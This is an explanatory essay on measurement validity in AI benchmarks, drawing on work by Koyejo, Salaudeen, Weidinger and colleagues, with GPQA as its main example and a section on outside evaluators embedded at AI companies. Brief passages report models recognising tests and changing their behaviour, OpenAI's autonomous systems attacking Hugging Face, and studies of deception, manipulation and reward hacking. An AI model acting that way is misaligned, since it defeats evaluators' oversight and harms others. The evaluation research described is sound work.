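# Evaluation science and measurement validity in the work of Sanmi Koyejo, Olawale Salaudeen and their co-authors

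## The authors, the papers and the idea of validity

Researchers and companies judge AI systems largely by benchmarks. A static benchmark is a fixed set of test items, scored the same way for every model, and its result is usually a single number, such as the percentage of correct answers. Validity concerns what people can justifiably conclude from such a number. Psychologists and educational testers developed the idea over the twentieth century for intelligence tests and school examinations. In 2025 two computer scientists, Sanmi Koyejo and Olawale Salaudeen, co-wrote two papers that treat AI evaluation as the same kind of measurement problem.

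In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) introduce the problem with an imagined system that accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students. One person concludes that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, and another that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. The score supports the second conclusion much less well, because human reasoning includes common sense, adaptability and the ability to monitor one's own thinking, and Olympiad answers are poor evidence of any of these.

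The textbook conclusion is safer, though perhaps less safe than Salaudeen and colleagues suggest. They justify it by saying that Olympiad problems often involve advanced undergraduate techniques, including linear algebra. But the competition covers only mathematics that contestants can learn before university (mostly algebra, geometry, combinatorics and number theory), and they do not need a course in linear algebra. So even this more modest conclusion needs some evidence of its own.

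### Who wrote what

Koyejo is an assistant professor of computer science at Stanford and an adjunct associate professor at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, according to Stanford University. He leads the Stanford Trustworthy AI Research (STAIR) lab. The lab's *Research Topics* (2025) lists "AI Measurement Science" as one of three themes, and the work under that heading began before the two papers. It includes a 2023 paper in which Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Koyejo argued that apparently sudden jumps in language models' abilities can come from the researchers' choice of metric.

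Salaudeen did his PhD at Illinois with Koyejo as his adviser. His affiliation with STAIR comes from his move to Stanford in 2022 as a visiting student. His 2024 dissertation, whose title begins "Towards Externally Valid Machine Learning", was already about validity. He then held postdoctoral posts at MIT and at the Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard. In the summer of 2025 he announced a year at Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder of research. Its staff page for him, *Olawale Salaudeen*, lists him as a Visiting AI Scientist and the MIT and Broad posts as past. On his own website, which dates from the 2025–26 academic year, Salaudeen lists all three posts as current and says he is looking for a faculty position from autumn 2026.

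*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025), the earlier of the two papers, argues that the field should learn from how other industries test drugs, cars and aircraft. Its ten authors come from universities and AI companies. Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind and Inioluwa Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, led the paper as equal contributors. Their co-authors include Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research, Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, Deep Ganguli of Anthropic, Salaudeen and Koyejo. The preprint came out in March 2025, and the article appeared in April in *The Bridge*, the magazine of the US National Academy of Engineering, in an issue on the promises and risks of AI.

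"Measurement to Meaning" followed as a preprint in May 2025. Salaudeen, by then at MIT, and Anka Reuel of Stanford contributed equally as lead authors. Angelina Wang, of Stanford and Cornell Tech, shared senior authorship with Koyejo. Only Wang, Salaudeen and Koyejo are named on both papers. Koyejo presented the argument in an invited talk, *From Measurement to Meaning* (2025), at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR. A preliminary version of the paper then went to a workshop at NeurIPS 2025, another machine-learning conference, and Salaudeen lists the full paper as under review.

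### From a score to a claim

Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish between measurement, evaluation and claims, which reports of AI progress often conflate. Suppose a test consists of 20 Olympiad problems. The set of problems is the measurement instrument, though a survey or a user study could also be one. Measurement means assigning a value to a property of a system, such as an accuracy of 75% if it answers 15 of the 20 problems correctly. Evaluation means interpreting one or more measurements in context, for instance by judging that a system with this score is proficient in competition-level algebra. A claim is a statement or decision about the system that someone uses the evaluation to support, such as the statement that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human, or a decision to release it or regulate it more strictly. Article 51 of the EU AI Act, for example, refers to benchmarks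 as indicators for deciding which models carry systemic risk.

Evaluation requires measurement, but researchers can measure without evaluating, as when they collect raw scores to calibrate a new metric or look for outliers. In safety research, counting the harmful answers a chatbot gives to medical questions is measurement, and using that count to judge how safe the chatbot is in a clinical setting is evaluation. Calling the chatbot trustworthy is a claim, and it is much broader than the judgment about clinical safety.

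Every claim has an object, the thing it is about. A criterion is an object that people can measure directly, such as a system's accuracy on the questions in a particular linear algebra textbook. A construct is an abstract property, such as mathematical reasoning or trustworthiness, that people can measure only through indicators. Anyone could check a claim about accuracy on the textbook questions by running the system on them. No single set of questions would settle a claim about mathematical reasoning, because somebody must first say what mathematical reasoning consists of. The political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier called this step systematization, which means turning a broad concept into an explicit definition before choosing how to measure it.

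Salaudeen and colleagues define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of a score for a given use, a definition they take from the 2014 standards of the main American testing associations. The score of 75% may therefore support the textbook claim reasonably well and the reasoning claim hardly at all, but the score itself is neither valid nor invalid. Hawkins, Sawatzky and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *The argument-based approach to validity* to health researchers who ask for a "valid measure".

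### Five forms of validity

Salaudeen and colleagues take five forms of validity from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement. They leave out face validity, one of the oldest forms, which means only that a test looks right. In 1947 the psychologist Charles Mosier wrote that it flatters unwary test makers.

Content validity concerns whether a test includes the relevant cases. Testers usually rely on experts to judge it, and in 1975 Charles Lawshe proposed a way to measure their agreement. If *n* of *N* experts consider an item essential to the test, its content validity ratio is (*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2), which ranges from −1 to 1. If 2 of 12 mathematicians considered an Olympiad problem essential to a test of linear algebra, for example, its ratio would be about −0.67, a poor result for the textbook claim. Before rating the problem for the reasoning claim, the panel would have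 to agree on what reasoning includes.

Criterion validity concerns whether a score predicts an outcome of interest or agrees with an accepted standard. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl (1955) described the usual procedure, in which the tester gives the test, obtains an independent measure of the criterion on the same subjects, and computes a correlation. The study is one of predictive validity if the criterion is measured later, and of concurrent validity if both measures are taken at about the same time. Concurrent validity matters when one test is to replace another, such as a multiple-choice spelling test in place of dictation, which is their example. With AI the subjects are models, and a system that does well on both Olympiad problems and textbook exercises is a single data point. Computing a correlation requires many systems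 whose scores differ. If nearly all of them score close to 100%, the range of scores is too narrow to reveal a relationship, a problem psychometricians call restricted range.

Construct validity concerns whether the test measures the intended construct and not something else, and it has several parts. Structural validity requires the structure of the test to match that of the construct. If mathematical reasoning has distinct subskills, for example, scores on the problems should group by subskill. Convergent validity requires the score to correlate with other measures of the same construct, such as expert assessments of the system's reasoning. Discriminant validity requires it not to correlate with measures of different constructs, such as verbal fluency or memorization. Discriminant validity is especially hard to establish for AI, because a model whose training data included the Olympiad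 problems and their solutions could score well by recall, and its accuracy alone would not distinguish recall from reasoning.

External validity is whether a result holds in other settings. Salaudeen and colleagues illustrate it a little loosely, using the step from Olympiad problems to textbook questions in different formats, which they elsewhere treat as a matter of criterion validity. A clearer example would keep the mathematics the same and change how the problems are presented, for example by rewording or translating them. If accuracy fell sharply, the original score would have held only for the original presentation.

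Consequential validity concerns whether the effects of using and interpreting a test are acceptable. Even when a score measures Olympiad mathematics very well, developers who prize it may neglect other kinds of reasoning, and the research field may narrow as a result.

### Reliability

Reliability, the consistency of a measurement when it is repeated, is different from validity. If the system takes the same 20 problems ten times and gets 15 right each time, the measurement is very reliable, but this doesn't strengthen the claim about reasoning. Weidinger and colleagues want a measurement instrument to have both consistency, which includes reliability, and generalizability, which is how they explain external validity. They also point out that generative AI systems can give different outputs for the same input, so evaluators cannot assume consistency.

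The choice of problems also adds variation. If the 20 problems are a random sample from a large pool, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 20), or about 10 percentage points. Accuracy on another 20 problems from the same pool could easily be 65% or 85%.

Reliability does not establish validity, but low reliability limits the evidence for validity that anyone can find. In classical test theory, the expected correlation between two tests cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the Olympiad test has a reliability of 0.6 and the textbook test has a reliability of 0.9, their expected correlation is at most about 0.73, even if the underlying abilities are perfectly correlated. Salaudeen and colleagues accordingly list high measurement error among the risks to convergent validity.

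### Four views of validity

Psychometricians disagree about what validity is a property of and how its various forms fit together. To see how their views differ, suppose that, across many models, Olympiad accuracy predicts textbook accuracy well, but only because recall of standard techniques raises both scores.

From 1950 to 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what test-makers should investigate before publishing a test. It distinguished four types of validity: content, predictive, concurrent and, as a new term, construct validity. Construct validity was for traits that no single outcome can adequately measure. College grades depend on grading habits as well as intelligence, so a test that predicts grades may still be a poor measure of intelligence. After the committee finished, Cronbach and Meehl proposed validating claims about such traits with a nomological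 network, a map of how constructs relate to one another and to what people can observe. They also held that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". In the invented case, the same test supports the inference from Olympiad problems to textbook questions but not the inference to reasoning.

In 1995, Samuel Messick placed every form of validity under construct validity. He argued that evidence about content and criteria bears on what a score means, so it belongs in one overall judgment, along with the consequences of interpreting and using the test. That judgment would include the correlation with textbook accuracy, the discovery about recall and any harm from overrating the models.

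Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden took a much narrower view in 2004, treating validity as a property of the test itself. They held that a test is valid if and only if it measures the construct it is supposed to measure, which requires differences in the construct to cause differences in the scores. How people use the scores, and with what effects, is a separate question. On this view, the Olympiad problems in the invented case are not a valid test of mathematical reasoning, even though they are a useful predictor, because recall causes the differences between models' scores.

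Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen objected in 2007 to treating construct validity as the whole of validity. They argued that this hides differences between the uses of tests and the kinds of evidence those uses need. Someone who only wants to forecast textbook accuracy can rely on the correlation and leave "mathematical reasoning" undefined. Someone testing a theory of how models reason cannot, and someone deciding whether to deploy a model also has to look at the effects of the decision. Salaudeen and colleagues place their framework closest to this view.

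## The case for an evaluation science

AI researchers built static benchmarks so that research groups could work towards a shared goal and compare their methods on the same test items. Weidinger and colleagues accept that benchmarks served this purpose well, but they object to how people now use the scores. Developers cite them when deciding whether to release a model and when marketing it, and officials use them in procurement guidelines and policy. A benchmark tests a system's outputs in one context, and the result may not predict how the system behaves in a different field or with different users, so a hospital choosing a chatbot for its patients can learn very little from the chatbot's place on a leaderboard.

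Red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior, and one-off audits can uncover faults that benchmarks miss, but they don't provide systematic assurance. A red team that finds ten faults has not estimated how many remain or how often ordinary users will encounter them. If a different team attacks the next model in a different way, the results don't show which model is safer. Weidinger and colleagues also warn against assuming that generative AI must have passed thorough tests because it is widely used. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law*, a court of appeals rejected similar reasoning about medicines in 1970, when it ruled that commercial success alone is not substantial evidence of a drug's safety and efficacy.

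Weidinger and colleagues want evaluation to become a science, in which researchers have theories about what they study and derive testable hypotheses from them. For example, a theory of how chatbots give medical advice might predict that accuracy falls when patients describe symptoms in their own words. A test of this would have to be reliable and give results that hold from one clinic to another. Researchers would then use the results to improve both the theory and the test. AI researchers instead produce benchmarks quickly and expect each to lose most of its usefulness within months. They often replace it with one that is just harder, which doesn't make it a better measure of the same thing.

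### Performance in real use

Other industries test products in stages before release, because faults found early are cheaper to fix and endanger fewer people. New drugs go through preclinical tests, and engineers test aircraft in simulation first. Some harms still appear only in use. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Reports to a US database of adverse events helped reveal the problem, and a warning and an adjusted dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17 followed. In another case they describe, an FDA incident database revealed medical-device failures that differed by race, which informed new guidance on who should take part in trials before release.

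Evaluators of generative AI have mostly tested the model alone. Weidinger and colleagues cite a 2024 review which found that, by December 2023, less than 6% of generative AI evaluations accounted for interactions between people and AI, and less than 10% considered the broader context. They want monitoring after release and longer studies of users. They also see promise in benchmarks that draw on real conversations, such as AllenAI's WildBench.

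Vaccine monitoring requires dose counts as well as a database of complaints. Health agencies know roughly how many doses each age group has received, so they can convert reports of myocarditis into a rate and compare it with the usual rate. With a chatbot, usually only the developer knows how many similar conversations took place, and a harmful conversation may not result in a diagnosis. An incident database for AI would therefore be much less informative unless companies also shared usage data.

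Koyejo told TIME for its profile *Sanmi Koyejo* (2026) that a hospital, school district or regulator should be able to ask whether an evaluation means anything in its own setting and "get an answer with an error bar."

### Refining what is measured

Carmakers and lawmakers first blamed drivers for road deaths, and responded with driver education, licenses and laws against drunk driving. When accidents kept rising, attention turned to seatbelts and to "crashworthiness", or how well a car's design protects people in a crash. European regulators later widened the idea to include pedestrians and cyclists. Each new definition of a safe car required new tests.

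Weidinger and colleagues' other example is the thermometer. Early instruments gave different readings, and their makers could not check which liquid expanded evenly with temperature unless they already had a thermometer they trusted. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault got around this by checking which kinds of thermometer agreed among themselves. Air thermometers did, while mercury thermometers made with different glass did not. AI researchers have a similar problem, since nobody has an independent measure of reasoning against which to check a reasoning benchmark. Weidinger and colleagues recommend comparing several imperfect methods. (They are less careful about the later history, linking the Kelvin scale to quantum mechanics, although Kelvin proposed it in 1848 on the basis of thermodynamics.)

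Misinformation shows how such a comparison might work. Evaluators can judge factual accuracy from a model's output, but they need user studies to find out whether people believe a false answer, and studies of the wider systems in which people use the model to find out how that answer spreads. Weidinger and colleagues also imagine a company learning from monitoring that its model writes working code that users often misunderstand and misapply. Benchmark designers could then test whether code is legible as well as whether it runs.

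### Institutions, and a mistake about the FDA

Good tests also need organizations that can pay for them and act on the results. Weidinger and colleagues' main example is the FDA, but they get its history out of order. They say that campaigning by the chemist Harvey Wiley and the journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams led to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which led to the creation of the FDA. They also place Wiley's "Poison Squad" experiments, in which volunteers ate food containing chemical preservatives, at the FDA.

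The FDA's own account is different. According to its *Harvey Washington Wiley*, Congress provided $5,000 for the experiments in 1902, when Wiley was chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture. The experiments drew attention to the need for a national law, which Congress passed in 1906 and Wiley's Bureau of Chemistry enforced. Wiley resigned in 1912 and died in 1930, the year the agency took its present name. The FDA's *Part II* describes the disaster that preceded the 1938 Act. In 1937 an untested medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, made with a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The Act required manufacturers to prove that a drug was safe before selling it.

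Public money made Wiley's experiments possible, as Weidinger and colleagues say, but the experiments came before the regulator and helped create it. They didn't settle the science, since the Secretary of Agriculture appointed a board to repeat them. The law didn't require proof of safety before sale until 36 years after the experiments began, or proof of effectiveness until 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. Better measurement of AI could likewise build support for regulation long before any regulator requires such measurement.

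In road safety, Ralph Nader and other campaigners helped secure a 1966 law that set up the agency now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The agency enforces standards and monitors cars' braking and handling, and by the early 1980s this work had led to the recall of millions of vehicles and tires. Weidinger and colleagues cite the agency's estimate of 613,501 lives saved between 1960 and 2012. That period starts six years before the law, so the agency's work cannot account for the whole figure.

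Cost is already an obstacle to shared testing in AI. In 2022 researchers ran HELM, a Stanford suite of benchmarks, once on 30 models. They paid $38,000 in fees for the commercial models, even though Anthropic and Microsoft let them use theirs for free. The open models took 20,000 hours on A100 graphics processors (GPUs), or more than two years' work for a single GPU. Researchers could run older language benchmarks on a laptop within a few hours. HELM is still cheap compared with a clinical trial, and studies that follow real users for months would probably cost far more than HELM. Some useful norms cost very little, though. Weidinger and colleagues report that Model Cards, a documentation template that asks for results by demographic group, made such breakdowns more common.

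### Where the comparison breaks down

Generative AI differs from a drug or a car mainly in having no fixed purpose. A drug trial begins with a particular condition and outcome, even though doctors also prescribe drugs for unapproved uses. Developers deliberately leave a chatbot's uses open, so testers fall back on vague targets such as "general intelligence".

Varying outputs are less of a problem for the comparison. Patients also respond differently to the same drug, so researchers treat many patients and report the uncertainty. Evaluators can similarly run the same input many times. But repetition doesn't help them trace an output back to the training data or the design, so the effect of changing the system remains hard to predict.

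Effects that develop over time are harder to measure. Someone who confides in a chatbot for months may come to depend on it, and no test of single answers would detect this. A long study might, but the developer would probably have replaced the model by the time the study ended, whereas an approved drug keeps the same active ingredient. The findings would apply to the new model only if researchers understood which features of the old one had caused the dependence. The need for that understanding is perhaps the best reason to want a science of evaluation and not just more tests.

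Weidinger and colleagues respond to these difficulties by proposing a behavioral approach, in which evaluators treat the system as a black box and study what it does in particular real settings. Nobody can test every use, so they suggest starting with high-risk fields such as medicine, law, education and finance, or with the most vulnerable groups, and they acknowledge that this choice is a value judgment. Testing by setting would give an AI system something like a drug's approved use. But good results in a clinic would be weak evidence of how the same model performs in other uses, and patients can ask a general chatbot for medical advice at home.

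Unlike a drug, an AI model can also sometimes recognize a test and change its behavior, which Weidinger and colleagues do not discuss. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the AI safety organization Apollo Research gives this as one reason why it considers tests of the final model insufficient. Another is that dangerous behavior may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies, with the same access as employees.

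### The measurement science since 2025

In the talk *Beyond Benchmarks* (March 2025), Koyejo proposed turning a collection of benchmarks into "a rigorous measurement science". Stanford's AI Measurement Science lab, or AIMS, now develops methods, courses and software for this purpose. Its Measurement Data Bank holds results for individual test items, including nearly 1.2 million items on reasoning and about 444,000 on safety. Other researchers can use such data to estimate each item's difficulty and the error in a score, which they cannot do from an average. The 2026 entries in AIMS's *Research* include SWE-chat, a collection of real users' interactions with coding agents. Weidinger and colleagues wanted to feed this kind of evidence back into benchmarks.

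The lab's textbook, Truong and Koyejo's *AI Measurement Science* (updated June 2026), starts from the idea that evaluation is inference, because evaluators observe answers and must estimate hidden properties, such as ability, from them. One of its simplest methods is the Rasch model, which psychometricians use for school tests. If a system has ability *θ* and a question has difficulty *b*, the probability of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*)). A system whose ability exceeds the difficulty by 1.1 units will answer correctly about 75% of the time. Once evaluators know how difficult the questions are, they can compare systems that answered different questions, provided that a single ability explains the answers.

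Truong and Koyejo also describe a risk in using one language model to judge the answers of others. If the judge always favors whichever answer comes first, its ratings may be highly reliable and still wrong. Their standard for validity is stricter than the one in "Measurement to Meaning". They organize the evidence under the same five forms but adopt a causal condition like that of Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden.

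Evaluation results are still poorly reported. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026), which has Koyejo among its senior authors, combined public results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks in a common format. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, such as a generation or prompting setting. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers could not check it against anyone else's.

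### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, two leading developers began to admit outside evaluators. On October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The company said this followed from its own September commitment and from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary pledges. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face. These events can explain the timing without assuming any influence from Weidinger and colleagues' paper.

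Under the October terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it considers them justified. Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Under the broader terms for this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused to provide the full report. In its letter of December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company accepted that "this makes it hard for others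 to verify METR's work."

These evaluators enter by agreement with the company, which helps decide what they may see, whereas an FDA inspector has a legal right to enter a factory. Access alone isn't enough, either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports the view of Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter.

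OpenAI's program is more restricted. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. They can publish their findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Critics told NPR that the assignments were narrow and that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the limits of its access, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

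One of the four projects is a study of validity. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored).

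## What a benchmark score supports

Most people who rely on AI evaluations have only a published score from a benchmark that somebody else designed, and they have to work out what the score is evidence for. The outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can instead look for tests that suit their questions. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote "Measurement to Meaning" largely for people who have only the score.

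Salaudeen and colleagues argue that evidence is valid only in relation to a particular claim. A benchmark that measures reasoning badly may still be good evidence for something narrower, so a flaw in the benchmark is often a reason to narrow the claim rather than discard the score. Wallach and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, instead define a concept first and then design a way to measure it. Salaudeen and colleagues think this is worthwhile too, but they doubt that anyone could build a tailored evaluation for every claim, and the number of existing benchmarks is already unwieldy.

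Their main example is GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Question Answering), which David Rein and colleagues introduced in 2023. It has 448 expert-written multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognized in retrospect. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, even though they could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour on each question. Guessing among four options would give 25%. A system based on GPT-4 scored 39%.

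### From the score to the claim

The first question in the decision procedure is whether the claim is about a criterion, such as accuracy on physics questions, or a construct, such as scientific reasoning. If it is about a criterion, the next question is whether the test measured that criterion or something different. If it measured something different, the third question is whether the score predicts the claimed criterion directly or only through a construct. The answers determine which evidence matters most.

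GPQA directly measures how accurately a model answers graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A claim about that accuracy therefore depends mainly on content validity, meaning that the questions cover all three fields, and external validity, meaning that the result holds outside the test conditions. Salaudeen and colleagues regard criterion and construct validity as trivially satisfied for this claim.

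A claim that the model would pass a PhD qualifying exam is about a different criterion, the exam result, so it depends on criterion validity. Researchers would give both tests to many models and check whether GPQA accuracy predicts exam results. If it did, they could support the claim without defining scientific reasoning.

Without such data, someone might argue that a high GPQA score indicates scientific reasoning, and that a system with scientific reasoning will do well in the exam. This argument depends on construct validity. A prediction about medical diagnosis would also need a step from scientific reasoning to medical reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues want evidence for the link between these two constructs, as well as for their links to the tests. The general claim that the model can reason needs all five forms of validity, especially construct validity.

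Arguments that go through constructs need a nomological network, which is Cronbach and Meehl's term for a map of how constructs relate to each other and to observations. Psychologists have one for the Wechsler intelligence tests. In it, arithmetic scores indicate working memory, and matrix reasoning scores (from completing visual patterns) indicate fluid reasoning. Someone who wants to infer one score from the other can follow the links through these constructs and check those links against data.

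AI researchers have no agreed map of how abilities relate to one another. The map for humans may not apply to models, since abilities that go together in people may not go together in models. Without a map, nobody knows which tests should correlate with GPQA and which shouldn't. If GPQA accuracy correlated strongly with accuracy on a law exam, one researcher could take this as evidence of general reasoning and another as evidence that both tests reward memorized facts. Salaudeen and colleagues call such a map a missing piece and leave building one to later work. Their procedure can therefore show that a claim about reasoning needs this kind of support, but can't yet provide it.

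### Rating three claims about GPQA

Salaudeen and colleagues rate three claims people make based on GPQA scores, using only the evidence in the original GPQA paper. They describe the ratings as subjective. A rating of "reasonable" means the evidence addresses the obvious risks to validity, though it may still have weaknesses.

| Form of validity | Multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | Specialized science questions in general | General reasoning |
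|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Reasonable | Caution | Caution |
| Criterion | Reasonable | Caution | Insufficient |
| Construct | Reasonable (not needed) | Caution | Insufficient |
| External | Reasonable | Caution | Insufficient |
| Consequential | Caution | Caution | Caution |

The multiple-choice claim does well on content validity because experts wrote the questions and the gap between experts and non-experts shows that they require specialized knowledge, though some subfields may have too many questions or too few. For criterion validity, Salaudeen and colleagues accept human experts' accuracy as an outside standard. They rate external validity as reasonable because the format resembles real academic tests, although nobody had compared GPQA accuracy with results on other science tests. They are cautious about consequences because people may mistake a high score for real expertise.

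The criterion rating seems generous. Cronbach and Meehl's procedure requires an independent second measure of the models, but the accuracy of human experts on GPQA shows how hard the questions are for people. This does little to weaken the multiple-choice claim, because the test directly measured what that claim describes. The models' accuracy on these 448 questions is known, but extending the result to other graduate-level questions requires a definition of "graduate-level", which Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge may vary between schools and over time.

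If the claim covers specialized science questions in general, every rating either drops to caution or stays there. GPQA leaves out medicine, engineering and other fields. Its questions are all multiple choice, which may reward recognizing an answer more than working one out. The GPQA paper gives no evidence that scores predict performance on other specialized assessments, or that they carry over to written exams, oral defenses or research proposals.

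Researchers have collected such evidence for ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Simon Kornblith and colleagues showed in 2018 that models with higher ImageNet accuracy also tended to do better on other image-classification tasks. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore rate criterion validity as reasonable for the claim that ImageNet reflects how well models learn transferable visual features, but they consider it insufficient for the claim that ImageNet reflects visual understanding.

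The claim about general reasoning has the least support. The GPQA questions require more than recall of facts, so content validity doesn't get the lowest rating. But the original paper doesn't compare GPQA scores with results on tests designed for reasoning, such as the logic sections of the LSAT, the US law school admission test. It also doesn't show that models with high scores do well on logic puzzles or legal and philosophical arguments.

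Construct validity fails mainly because a model might have memorized the relevant material. It may have learned from an obscure page that no human searcher would reach in half an hour, so the non-experts' failure to find the answers with a search engine doesn't rule this out. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which scores vary together, to separate reasoning from memorization.

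The consequences get the same rating for all three claims, which is odd. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that people who overrate a model's reasoning may replace workers with ill-suited technology, and this danger is surely greater when the claim is broad and poorly supported.

Decision-makers still have to decide how to act on the ratings. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend that they first settle how much risk they will accept, then require more evidence where mistakes would do more harm. Weak evidence of reasoning might be enough to use a model in a puzzle game, but for medical triage the researchers would want strict conditions and independent replication.

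### Precision, and the scores in 2026

A precise score can still leave a broad claim unsupported. A calculation that is not in "Measurement to Meaning" shows why. Suppose a model answers 80% of the 448 questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 448), or about 1.9 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 76% to 84%, which is precise enough for most purposes. Ten times as many questions of the same kind would reduce the standard error to 0.6 points, but they would not better support the claim about general reasoning, because they would have the same format and cover the same three sciences.

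Developers seem to report their benchmark scores accurately. Epoch AI ran GPQA on leading models and found no significant differences from the developers' own figures. For GPT-5, OpenAI had reported 85.7%, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%, with a standard error of 2.2 points.

Most recent scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that the expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts did not. On September 1, 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the top score, 95.45%, on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, an independent leaderboard. OpenAI's model announcement that month, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 96.0% for the new model, 95.3% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 93.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores have reached the ceiling. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its index of model intelligence on September 4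 for the same reason.

Salaudeen and colleagues had counted the models' shortfall against human experts as a safeguard. While experts scored 65% on GPQA and a GPT-4 system scored 39%, nobody could cite the benchmark as evidence that AI had overtaken scientists. That safeguard is gone, even though the 65% is not a fair comparison for the Diamond subset, whose selection favors questions that experts got right. To stay ahead of the models, a new group of experts would have to score above 96% on Diamond, which is hard to believe when the original experts reached at most 74% on the full set.

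The safeguard was already weak when the preprint appeared in May 2025. OpenAI had released o3 the month before, and o3 scores 84% in Vals AI's tests. Salaudeen and colleagues noted that models had improved quickly but still listed the shortfall as a strength. Without that shortfall, the caution about consequences should probably be stronger.

High scores have also made GPQA less informative about differences between models. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 is about five questions out of 198. Other tests in OpenAI's announcement separate the leading models much more clearly. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, is only 1.4 points behind GPT-6 Astra on GPQA Diamond, but it scored 7.8% to GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well models cope with unfamiliar environments. (OpenAI changed two settings for GPT-6 Astra's run.) Gemini 3.8 Flash beat Claude Fable 5.1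 on GPQA Diamond but scored 19.1% to Claude Fable 5.1's 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. These comparisons give little reason to infer general ability from a GPQA score near the ceiling, though a few comparisons are not a validity study.

A proper study would have to include older models. Vals AI's archive covers a wide enough range, with 138 results from 27% to 95%. But the correlations would be hard to interpret. Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so GPQA accuracy would probably correlate with scores on almost any other test, including tests of quite different abilities.

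### Evidence from mathematical proofs

Much better evidence of mathematical reasoning came in autumn 2026, when AI systems proved results that mathematicians had been unable to prove. OpenAI's announcement includes two about the gaps between prime numbers. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently shown that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 240 apart, improving on a bound of 246 that had stood for more than a decade. GPT-6 Astra helped to lower the bound to 186. It also improved a term in a bound on unusually large gaps that had not changed for over 80 years.

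Proofs like these avoid the main weakness of GPQA as evidence of reasoning. The model could not have memorized a proof that nobody had written, and mathematicians can check every step, whereas a correct choice among four options may be a guess. But the proofs are evidence only about mathematics, and a list of successes doesn't show how often the system fails.

Salaudeen and colleagues want claims to rest on many evaluations, so the proofs support the claim that the best AI systems can reason about mathematics. That claim has far more support at the end of 2026 than it had in May 2025. But the proofs do not change what a GPQA score shows on its own. If a new model scored 96% on GPQA and had no other test results, the score would support the multiple-choice claim and little more, and GPT-6 Astra's achievements would not show that the new model can reason.

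### Why not one standard for every claim?

Salaudeen and colleagues side with Lissitz and Samuelsen by making the evidence needed depend on the claim. They worry that Messick's approach, which puts everything under construct validity, undervalues scores that are useful in practice. On a strict reading, even a forecast of exam results would need an account of scientific reasoning that nobody has. A follower of Messick could reply that an overall judgment can still give most weight to a good correlation. Salaudeen and colleagues reject Borsboom's causal view because it leaves out how people use the scores, and they are mainly concerned with decisions, such as whether to deploy a model in a high-stakes setting.

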